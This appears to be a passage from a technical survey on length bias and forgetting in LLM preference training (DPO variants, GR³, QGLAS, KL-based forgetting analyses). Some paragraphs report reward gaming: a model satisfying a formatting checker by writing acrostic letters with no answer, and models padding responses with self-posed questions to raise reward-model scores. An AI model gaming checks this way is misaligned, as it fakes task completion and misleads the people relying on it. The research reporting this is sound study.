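|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| DPO with length term, α = 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.10 | −2.2 | 0.90 |
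| Length-normalized DPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SamPO, on average | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the length term favors short responses. Normalizing and down-sampling keep length from affecting the margin, but the model can still learn to write long responses if most of the chosen ones are long.

In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the length term kept answers about as long as the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the length term raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer when comparing models whose answers were about equally long. Models with a low β and a length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than models with β = 0.5 and no length term. The low-β models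 also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model. Raising β therefore shortens responses but also limits changes unrelated to length.

SimPO removes the reference model. It trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, with a required lead set by the target divided by β. With β = 10 and a target of 3, the required lead is 0.3 per token.

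Tests of these losses have given conflicting results. An appendix to *SimPO* added length normalization to DPO and found a significant gain only for Mistral-Base, whose preference data had a strong length bias. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and found that only the length-normalized version scored higher overall than the starting checkpoint. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 on pairs of responses from two small Qwen models, and the average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO.

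Length normalization does not reliably protect other skills either. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, averaged over seven tests of common sense and reasoning, DPO lost 2.80 points and SimPO lost 3.27. The paper's own method, N-DPO, which combines length normalization with a term that helps maintain probability mass, lost 0.98 points. Adding the same kind of term to SimPO did not help, and the loss was 3.41 points. DPO with an added SFT term gained 3.88 points, more than any change to the length calculation.

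A developer can also change the pairs instead of the loss. LIFT, or length-instruction fine-tuning, adds a length limit to some prompts and marks any response over the limit as rejected. If raters preferred a 300-token response to a 100-token one, but the new prompt asks for at most 200 tokens, the shorter response becomes the chosen one. The model then learns to follow the length requested in the prompt, much as it does from length instructions in supervised data.

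### Changing the reward

In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to control length through the reward is to subtract a fixed amount per token. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 0.9 and 600 tokens, and a poor one has a reward of 0.3 and 200 tokens. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens changes the rewards to −0.3 and −0.1, so the poor answer now scores higher. An empty answer with a reward of 0 would score higher than both.

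A weaker penalty would put these answers in the right order, but Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a penalty reduced task performance at every strength they tried. The model could always earn reward by writing less, whether or not it did the task well. Their method, GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward by

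1 / ( 1 + α × length / average length ),

where the average covers all responses sampled for the same prompt. With their α of 0.33, the good answer scores 0.60, the poor one 0.26 and an empty one still 0. Rewards must not be negative, because multiplying −1 by a small number would improve it. The researchers' rewards met this condition, because they had converted the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1 to make training more stable.

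They set α in a short trial at the start of training, choosing the largest value at which a response of average length with the highest reward in its group almost always scored above the group's average.

They then trained two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode off, against a reward model. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests on which a judge model compares a model's responses with a fixed baseline's.

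| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, since GR³ scored only 2.2 points higher than plain GRPO. But GRPO doubled response length, while GR³ scored at least as high with almost no extra tokens. On AlpacaEval, another judged benchmark, GRPO lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while raising its average response length from 737 tokens to 1,993.

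Using the group's average length also allows long answers to hard prompts. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, plain GRPO scored 41.0 with an average of 12,885 tokens. Training with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens lowered the score to 32.5, while GR³ scored 44.0 with 8,760 tokens.

However, rescaling can reverse the order of responses whose rewards are close. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and lengths of 600, 300 and 300 tokens. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Without length control, it reinforces the first response and discourages the third. After rescaling with α = 0.33, the scores are 0.348, 0.401 and 0.385, with an average of 0.378, so GRPO discourages the best response and reinforces the worst.

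Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) counted such reversals in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. When they applied GR³ to stored groups of responses with graded rewards, 11.73% of responses switched between being reinforced and being discouraged. When they first converted the same rewards to pass or fail, 0.30% switched. Length control that works well for mathematics may therefore be less safe for stories and advice.

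Their alternative, QGLAS, decides from quality alone which responses to reinforce, then gives a bonus to those shorter than the average reinforced response. The bonus is larger when the reinforced responses have similar rewards. The bonus can make a good response count for more, but it can't cause training to discourage that response.

The table shows average scores on instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing. Each method's share of the gain is measured relative to reinforcement learning on quality alone, and the token counts include reasoning.

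| Model | Training | Average score | Average tokens | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 20.46 | 3,792 | |
| Qwen3-4B | Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 42.95 | 6,571 | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Quality only | 60.30 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | GR³ | 55.14 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
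| GLM-4.7-Flash | QGLAS | 60.03 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

These results look worse for GR³ than those of Li, Lou and colleagues, but the two teams aimed for different response lengths. In the earlier experiment, GR³ kept Qwen3-8B's responses at about their original length. Here it made responses about a quarter shorter than before training, which probably reduced their quality. Still, GR³ lost some of the gain at every strength that Weng and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B.

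The averages also don't show that GLM-4.7-Flash got worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training, to 39.0 with QGLAS and to 36.6 with GR³. Reinforcement learning caused most of the drop, and length control added to it.

### Length control in a working system

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe how T-Tech trained a model that now handles 116 million requests a month from over 200 of the company's own applications. They developed the length control on Qwen3-8B, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model the company deployed. The table shows results on a Russian version of Arena-Hard and on a benchmark built from the company's requests.

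| Training of Qwen3-8B | Russian Arena-Hard | Tokens | Company benchmark | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.92 | 1,388 | 54.81 | 308 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.13 | 2,064 | 57.44 | 384 |
| DPO with more short chosen responses | 85.56 | 2,010 | 57.05 | 375 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 82.66 | 1,274 | 59.09 | 362 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.02 | 1,220 | 58.31 | 320 |

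DPO made responses on the Russian Arena-Hard 49% longer, and rebalancing the pairs towards short chosen responses barely reduced the increase. GRPO without a length penalty increased length even more. The model learned to add extra questions to its responses and answer them, because the reward model scored the longer text higher.

The penalty that worked compares each response's length with that of a much larger model's response to the same prompt. It scales the reward down as the response departs from that length, and reaches full strength at a deviation of 30%. It makes negative rewards more negative, so a bad long response always scores lower than it would without the penalty. The team also raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. Without that change, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores stagnated, and the model got worse at the tasks of the team's other specialist models.

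Two other results from the same project show how much length depends on the source of the reward. When the team added the company's own preference pairs to the reward model's training data, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses on the company benchmark averaged 362 tokens instead of 286 and scored about 2 points lower. In a separate run, where automatic checkers rewarded responses for obeying formatting rules, responses became shorter. When asked about allergies and told to make the first letters of the lines spell "EXAMPLE", the model wrote the seven letters on separate lines and gave no answer. Tsymboi and colleagues fixed this problem by lowering the reward for responses that passed the checker but whose reward-model scores were below a larger model's average.

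### Length-controlled win rates and bias substitution

If a judge favors long responses, a plain win rate can't show whether length control has hurt quality. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this bias. It is calculated by fitting a statistical model of the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and using it to predict how often each language model would win if both responses had the same length.

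The corrected win rate can still depend on length if the statistical model underestimates the effect of length on the judge. Suppose two models are equally good, and the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a win for every extra 100 tokens. A model that writes 200 tokens more than its rival wins 73% of comparisons. If the statistical model estimates the effect at only 0.3, the corrected win rate is 60% instead of 50%. The estimate could be too low because the judge values length more for some kinds of request than others. Long responses also tend to contain more headings, lists and examples, and correcting for length alone may not remove a judge's preference for those.

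In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one bias in training, such as a length bias, can shift optimization pressure to another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer answers right on TriviaQA, which tests factual questions with free-form answers. Its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

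A correlation between length and confidence is enough to produce such a shift. Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses are short and confident, 20% are short and hedged, 10% are long and confident, and 40% are long and hedged. If a length penalty makes each short response five times as likely relative to each long one, the share of confident responses rises from 40% to 53%, although nothing in the reward favors confidence. Short answers also have less room for qualifications and reasoning, which may explain some of the errors on TriviaQA.

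Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every response, because the trained model writes responses that the fixed set does not represent. Checking several features of the trained model's own output can distinguish the three cases. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell which case applied. They recommend testing at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) along with correctness.

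Their experiment used one small model and a subtractive penalty, a kind that Li, Lou and colleagues found harmful for other reasons. It shows that length control can cause bias substitution, but not that every form of length control does.

### Length differences and forgetting

The split of the DPO margin also suggests a link between length and forgetting. The gradient splits in the same way, because it is a sum over the chosen response's tokens minus a sum over the rejected response's tokens. When the responses are equally long, the part of the average per-token gradient that they share cancels. When one has 300 tokens and the other has 100, 200 times that shared part remains. Kim and colleagues argue that this remainder makes the weights move further without teaching the model anything more about the preference.

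They tested the idea on HH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sorted the pairs by how much the two responses differed in length, divided them into five equal groups, and trained a separate model on each. They measured the loss of capability as the fall in the average score on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K, and the preference gain as the rise in the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

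The researchers did the same for two other features. The reference margin is the chosen response's average log-probability per token under the starting model, minus the rejected one's. A large positive margin means the model already prefers the chosen response and has little to learn, while a large negative one means training has to overturn a strong preference. Text similarity measures how much the vocabulary of a prompt and its chosen response overlaps with examples of general tasks, with more weight on distinctive words. Each cell shows the loss of capability, then the preference gain, in percentage points.

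| Group of pairs | Length difference | Reference margin | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.38, 3.20 | 0.08, 3.33 | 0.95, 3.80 |
| Second | 0.82, 2.95 | 0.37, 3.46 | 1.43, 3.93 |
| Third | 1.77, 2.26 | 0.52, 4.02 | 0.73, 3.42 |
| Fourth | 1.35, 3.20 | 0.84, 3.33 | 0.84, 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 2.19, 3.12 | 3.48, 1.75 | 0.85, 1.67 |

Training on pairs with the largest differences in length reduced the model's capability almost six times as much as training on pairs with the smallest, for about the same preference gain. The fourth group did less damage than the third, so the loss does not rise steadily with length difference. Two short responses can't differ by hundreds of tokens, so the groups may also differ in total length and subject.

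An extreme reference margin did more damage than a difference in length, with a loss of 3.48 points in the highest group. Text similarity had no clear effect on forgetting, although Kim and colleagues expected similar text to interfere with existing skills. Similarity mainly predicted how little the model learned about the preferences.

The selection method, BALIGN, rescales the three risks to run from 0 to 1, adds them up and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. For Llama, it treats a longer chosen response and a longer rejected one as equally risky. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the second model tested, it weights a longer chosen response three times as heavily as a longer rejected one. Calculating the scores takes one pass through the starting model and no training.

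The main test kept 5% of the data, or about 2,200 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares BALIGN to the full set and to a random 5%. It again shows the loss of capability first, then the preference gain.

| Model and training goal | Full set | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35, 3.76 | 2.09, 3.16 | 0.86, 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42, 8.67 | 1.08, 7.00 | 0.93, 10.82 |
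| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31, 3.33 | 1.13, 1.92 | 0.38, 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49, 8.06 | 0.70, 3.46 | 0.13, 8.37 |

Much of the protection comes from training on less data. The full helpfulness set takes about 1,030 updates over three epochs, and 5% of it takes about 50. For Llama on harmlessness, training on a random 5% avoided most of the loss. BALIGN reduced the loss by only 0.15 points more, but its preference gain was 3.82 points larger.

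The choice of pairs still matters at a fixed size. Another selection method also keeps 5% of the pairs, choosing those that are easiest for separately trained DPO models. On the helpfulness data, it gave Llama the largest preference gain, at 5.64 points, but Llama lost 5.18 points of capability, almost as much as when trained on the full set. When Kim and colleagues left either length difference or the reference margin out of BALIGN's score, forgetting increased. Leaving out text similarity reduced the preference gain.

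Response length affects the measure of preference gain, which compares the total log-probabilities of two responses. A longer response usually has a lower total, so pairs with a short chosen response are easier to get right. Nobody rated the answers that the trained models wrote. The retention tests are also not fully independent of the method, because Kim and colleagues used part of the same benchmark data to choose its settings.

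The evidence covers two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, one preference dataset and one loss, ordinary DPO. The training was fairly aggressive. Djuhera and colleagues trained a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate and with the length-normalized loss. Its average over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 54.0 when trained on the best of their five original datasets. Their data and starting model were also different, so the comparison does not show which setting explains the different result. A developer whose model forgets during DPO can first try a lower learning rate and a random subset, then check whether filtering by length difference works better than a random subset of the same size.

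## Why fitting preferred responses damages other skills

Differences in length cannot fully explain forgetting, because SFT also causes it and trains on single responses rather than pairs. Researchers have proposed broader explanations, including how far the model moves from its starting point, what the training objective leaves out, and what a model picks up from a teacher's wording. Most of the evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, where the preferred responses are the correct ones.

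### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They used correct solutions from larger models for SFT on mathematics and chemistry. Because the results depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. At equal scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the SFT models lost much of theirs. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

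To look for the cause, the researchers built ParityMNIST, a task small enough for hundreds of complete training runs. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a 4. The network first learned this task and clothing recognition together. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

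Two networks can be equally accurate on this task but differ greatly in how far training has moved them from the starting network. Suppose the starting network gives each correct label a probability of 0.16 and each wrong one 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. If training raises every correct label to 0.198, the network is right 99% of the time, and its forward KL divergence from the starting network is 0.43. If training instead concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer, with 0.95 on the label 0 and 0.01 on each of the other even digits, accuracy is also 99%, but the divergence is 2.09.

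In the digit task, ParityMNIST, one SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL, all the methods fell on the same curve, and a quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the fit with forward KL was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

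A correlation like this could arise because longer training increases both divergence and forgetting, but an experiment with specially chosen labels gives stronger evidence. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over labels that was closest to the starting network's while always being correct, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a network trained by reinforcement learning also gave the same trade-off between learning the task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did. In this small task, then, forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

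They also offer a reason why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. Among all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model is the starting model with its errors removed. In the earlier example with three sound methods and one mistake, removing the mistake gives a divergence of 0.11, while always using method A gives 0.92. With rewards of 0 and 1, each update moves the model towards its current distribution with the errors removed, and the researchers prove that repeated updates lead to the closest correct distribution. The proof assumes a family of models that neural networks do not generally belong to. In practice, reinforcement learning can also reach a different distribution, as when the model in an earlier section learned to give only one of two equally rewarded numbers.

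### Where the distance law fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured the same divergence in language models in *Retaining by Doing* and found a weaker relationship. They trained models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers in an equation to reach a target. The table shows the forward KL divergence of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the new task, followed by its average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. Self-SFT is SFT on the starting model's own correct responses.

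| Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's responses | 61.1, 26.2 | 48.4, 28.9 | 1,254.7, 24.2 |
| Self-SFT | 52.4, 6.9 | 39.3, 34.6 | 796.7, 25.3 |
| GRPO | 2.6, 1.6 | 4.1, 0.3 | 70.6, −0.6 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss of other skills on every task, as the distance law predicts. But GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 without damaging the model's other skills, while Self-SFT on MMLU had a divergence of only 39.3 and lowered scores on other skills by 34.6 points. On MMLU, Self-SFT also caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT despite a smaller divergence. Across two small models and all the tasks and methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. The researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter is noise. Divergence also adds up over tokens, which makes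 tasks with long answers hard to compare with tasks with short ones.

A different objection comes from a study of a model's internal parts. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT. They then looked for the model's circuit, the set of attention heads it relied on to answer the questions. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the starting model's circuit, while the SFT model kept 52%. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its earlier skills, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's.

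The law of Shenfeld and colleagues concerns divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the retention tests, so this result does not refute the law. They also compared SFT with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, rather than with reinforcement learning alone. The circuit was the one for science questions, so its survival does not directly show that the parts responsible for other skills survived. The study does show that a larger change in outputs can go with better retention, at least in one model.

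There is a mathematical reason to measure divergence on old tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B × √( H × D / 2 ),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL divergence per token, measured on old prompts and the old model's responses. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a maximum of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 100 points and rules nothing out. A large divergence permits forgetting without making it inevitable, which is consistent with the circuit study.

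No such guarantee holds for divergence on the new task, which can indicate divergence on old tasks only when the tasks are similar. This may explain why the KL penalty protects other skills unreliably. Luo and colleagues found that GRPO's penalty, which covers only current prompts, did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Raising β a hundredfold in InstructGPT had similar results.

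### Objectives that leave out the old behavior

Forgetting can also follow from what the training objective asks for. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyzes a model with two modes, one for old behavior and one for new. Let β be the share of probability on the old mode (not the strength of a KL penalty, as in earlier sections). If the two modes have no outputs in common, the forward KL divergence from new data alone is

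ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + KL(new data‖new mode).

The second term does not depend on β, and the first is smallest at β = 0. Training therefore removes the old mode completely, even if the model already represents both modes perfectly.

For the reverse KL objective, the analysis uses a target that keeps a share α of the old behavior. The part that depends on the shares is then

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln( (1 − β)/(1 − α) ),

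which is smallest at β = α. The table compares the two objectives for α = 0.75, assuming that each mode is already correct. The last column adds forward KL with that same target.

| Share of old behavior, β | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, 75% old target | Forward KL, 75% old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | infinite |

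Forward KL also keeps the old mode if the target includes old behavior. The collapse in the second column comes from training only on new data, and the direction of the KL divergence is not enough to cause it. In the same analysis, the best β is λ when a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old mode.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target that includes old behavior, because its optimum reweights the reference model's responses. But Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without any penalty, so the two-mode analysis cannot explain their result. That analysis also leaves out prompts. In a real language model, chemistry answers and programs are responses to different prompts, so they do not compete for the same probability. Training on one can damage the other only through the weights they share.

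In this analysis, fine-tuning can lower a mode's probability or change its contents, and experiments suggest that these can happen at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which used an artificial grammar, fine-tuning quickly stopped a model from generating text with deleted rules. The model lost the ability to interpret those rules in context only after much longer training. A low test score may therefore mean that a model still has a skill but has stopped using it.

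### Training on the model's own responses

Chen and colleagues ran a simulation to see why reinforcement learning, whose reverse KL objective is known for dropping modes, would preserve old skills. They represented the old behavior and the new task as two bell curves and trained the model until its overlap with the new curve rose by 0.9.

When the model was a single bell curve, reverse KL reduced its overlap with the old behavior by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had two bell curves, one already near the old behavior, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12 and reverse KL left it almost unchanged. Forward KL shifted probability away from the curve near the old behavior to cover the new data, while reverse KL moved the other curve to the new data. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was further from the model's starting curves.

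This helps explain how a method can reduce the variety of a model's answers without making it forget other skills. Reverse KL may concentrate the answers to a new-task prompt on a few modes while leaving responses to unrelated prompts unchanged.

The researchers then tested larger models. The table shows the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare responses within a group.

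| Training | Model | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| REINFORCE | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| REINFORCE | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
| GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

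REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also caused little forgetting in most cases, so GRPO's group comparison does not explain why it causes little forgetting. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues concluded that on-policy data is the main reason forgetting stays low. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing methods on chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which used wrong answers from another model as negative examples, behaved like SFT.

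Forgetting also depends on how recently the model produced the data. Self-SFT, which uses the starting model's correct responses throughout training, caused severe forgetting. Iterative SFT, which samples new responses at the start of every epoch, was about as accurate as SFT or better, with little or no forgetting.

The failure of Self-SFT is surprising because the starting model's correct responses come from the error-free distribution closest to that model. But the researchers sampled only five responses per prompt, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. Training on such a small sample can fit the model to those particular responses and move it well past the target distribution, as in the earlier small-sample examples. The large divergences measured after Self-SFT are consistent with this explanation.

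On-policy data is not strictly necessary to prevent forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that a lower learning rate and smaller batches removed essentially all the forgetting in the worst SFT case in the table, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. On-policy data also may not be enough on its own. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that catastrophic forgetting returned in robot-control models when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with SFT, and also when they kept reinforcement learning but stopped using either LoRA or a large pretrained model.

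### How a preferred wording can cause errors

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct link between narrowing and forgetting. It studies a linear classifier, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of numbers describing the prompt. Several wordings express the same answer, and the teacher is always right but prefers some wordings. The paper proves that learning this preference can make the classifier give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

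In a simplified example, each prompt has two numbers, s and z. The right answer is yes if s is positive and no if s is negative. The number z describes the topic and does not affect the answer.

1. Each wording's score has a meaning part, shared by all wordings of the same answer, and a style part of its own. The classifier gives the wording with the highest score.
2. At the start, the style parts are zero. The meaning part for yes exceeds the one for no by 2s, so every answer is correct.
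3. In the new task, z averages 2. The teacher always writes "Yes" and never "Correct", but uses "No" and "Incorrect" equally often.
4. SFT raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "Correct" on prompts where the answer is yes. Since z is usually positive there, "Yes" gains weight on z and "Correct" loses it. The meaning part gains no weight on z, because the updates from yes prompts and no prompts cancel.
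5. Suppose the style parts reach +0.5z and −0.5z. For positive z, the best yes wording now leads the best no wording by 2s + 0.5z. The boundary between yes and no has moved from s = 0 to s = −z/4.

An old question with s = −0.2 and z = 2 had a score difference of −0.4, so the classifier correctly answered "No". The difference is now +0.6, so it answers "Yes". If s follows a standard normal distribution, about 19% of old questions with z = 2 change from right to wrong, even though the teacher never gave a wrong answer. Old questions with z = 0 are unaffected.

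Reinforcement learning gives "Yes" and "Correct" the same reward. If the two wordings start out equally likely, they receive the same updates and the style parts stay at zero. Liang and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, reinforcement learning then makes no errors on either task, while SFT makes errors on both for a limited period during training. The SFT result requires that the new prompts have a nonzero average in directions irrelevant to the answer, and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other.

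Their simulations of eight tasks in sequence agreed with the theory. With nearly exact updates, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate and reinforcement learning caused none. The difference disappeared when the teachers used all wordings equally or when the irrelevant averages were zero. With only 25 training prompts per task, reinforcement learning also made some errors, but fewer than SFT at the same learning rate.

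The mechanism plausibly applies to preferred responses, which often share a tone or format unrelated to whether they are correct. But the proof covers only single-token answers, fixed descriptions of the prompts and a starting model with no preference among wordings. Real language models meet none of these conditions. The errors the theory predicts also disappear if SFT continues long enough with small steps. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained models that differed greatly in variety but had similar factual scores, so the link between the two is not inevitable in practice.

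### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

Models trained with reinforcement learning forget less than models trained with SFT in many comparisons, but they still forget. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting of the earlier tasks. They argue that previous studies did not detect this because the tasks in those studies were too alike, or so old that the models had probably seen similar material in pretraining.

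A model can lose abilities even while training on a fixed set of prompts. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate two quantities that an average score combines. Attained gain is the rise from a model's initial success rate on each problem to its best so far, and unrecovered loss is the fall from that best to the current rate. Suppose a model could always solve four of ten problems at the start, has solved eight at one checkpoint or another, and can now solve six. Its attained gain is 40 percentage points, and its unrecovered loss is 20 because it forgot two problems. The average score shows only the net rise of 20 points.

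Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points on competition mathematics but lost 17.5 that it did not recover, so its score rose by only 10.7. Repeating earlier correct solutions during training reduced the unrecovered loss to 4.5 points.

The order of the data seems to be part of the cause. As the model changes, so do the responses it samples and the problems that provide a useful reward. The researchers saved the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. Training in the original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For a Llama model learning to program, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. On-policy data may therefore protect unrelated skills but still let the model forget earlier solutions to the task it is learning.

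Forgetting can also stop further learning. On arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits, a model stopped producing correct answers to problems it had once solved. Training then had no correct answers to reward, so it could not restore the lost ability, and accuracy stalled at 31.8%. Accuracy reached 58.6% when training included repeated solutions.

### The match between teacher and student

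The same training responses can damage one model much more than another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-14B-Base got worse in several areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse in every area outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-14B-Base's closer match with the model that produced the solutions.

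Instruction tuning may also contribute to the difference. The Gemma model had already been through it and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma may have had more skills to lose. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems also changed the two models' performance in opposite directions on many other tasks, which suggests that the starting model matters even without a teacher.

The researchers attribute the damage to changes in which strategies the model prefers. In their simplified account, the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and its preferences among strategies carry over between similar prompts. SFT makes the model favor the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while reinforcement learning makes it favor every strategy that works on the training problems. Suppose the starting model uses algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and guessing 20%, and a different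 kind of puzzle can be solved only by search. If preferences carry over fully, the long-run results are as follows.

| Training | Algebra | Search | Guessing | Success on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 30% |
| SFT on algebra solutions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, algebra and search both work | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, only algebra works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

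This is a second way narrowing can cause forgetting, since a strategy that is redundant for the training problems may be essential for others. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's performance on one task and worsen it on another.

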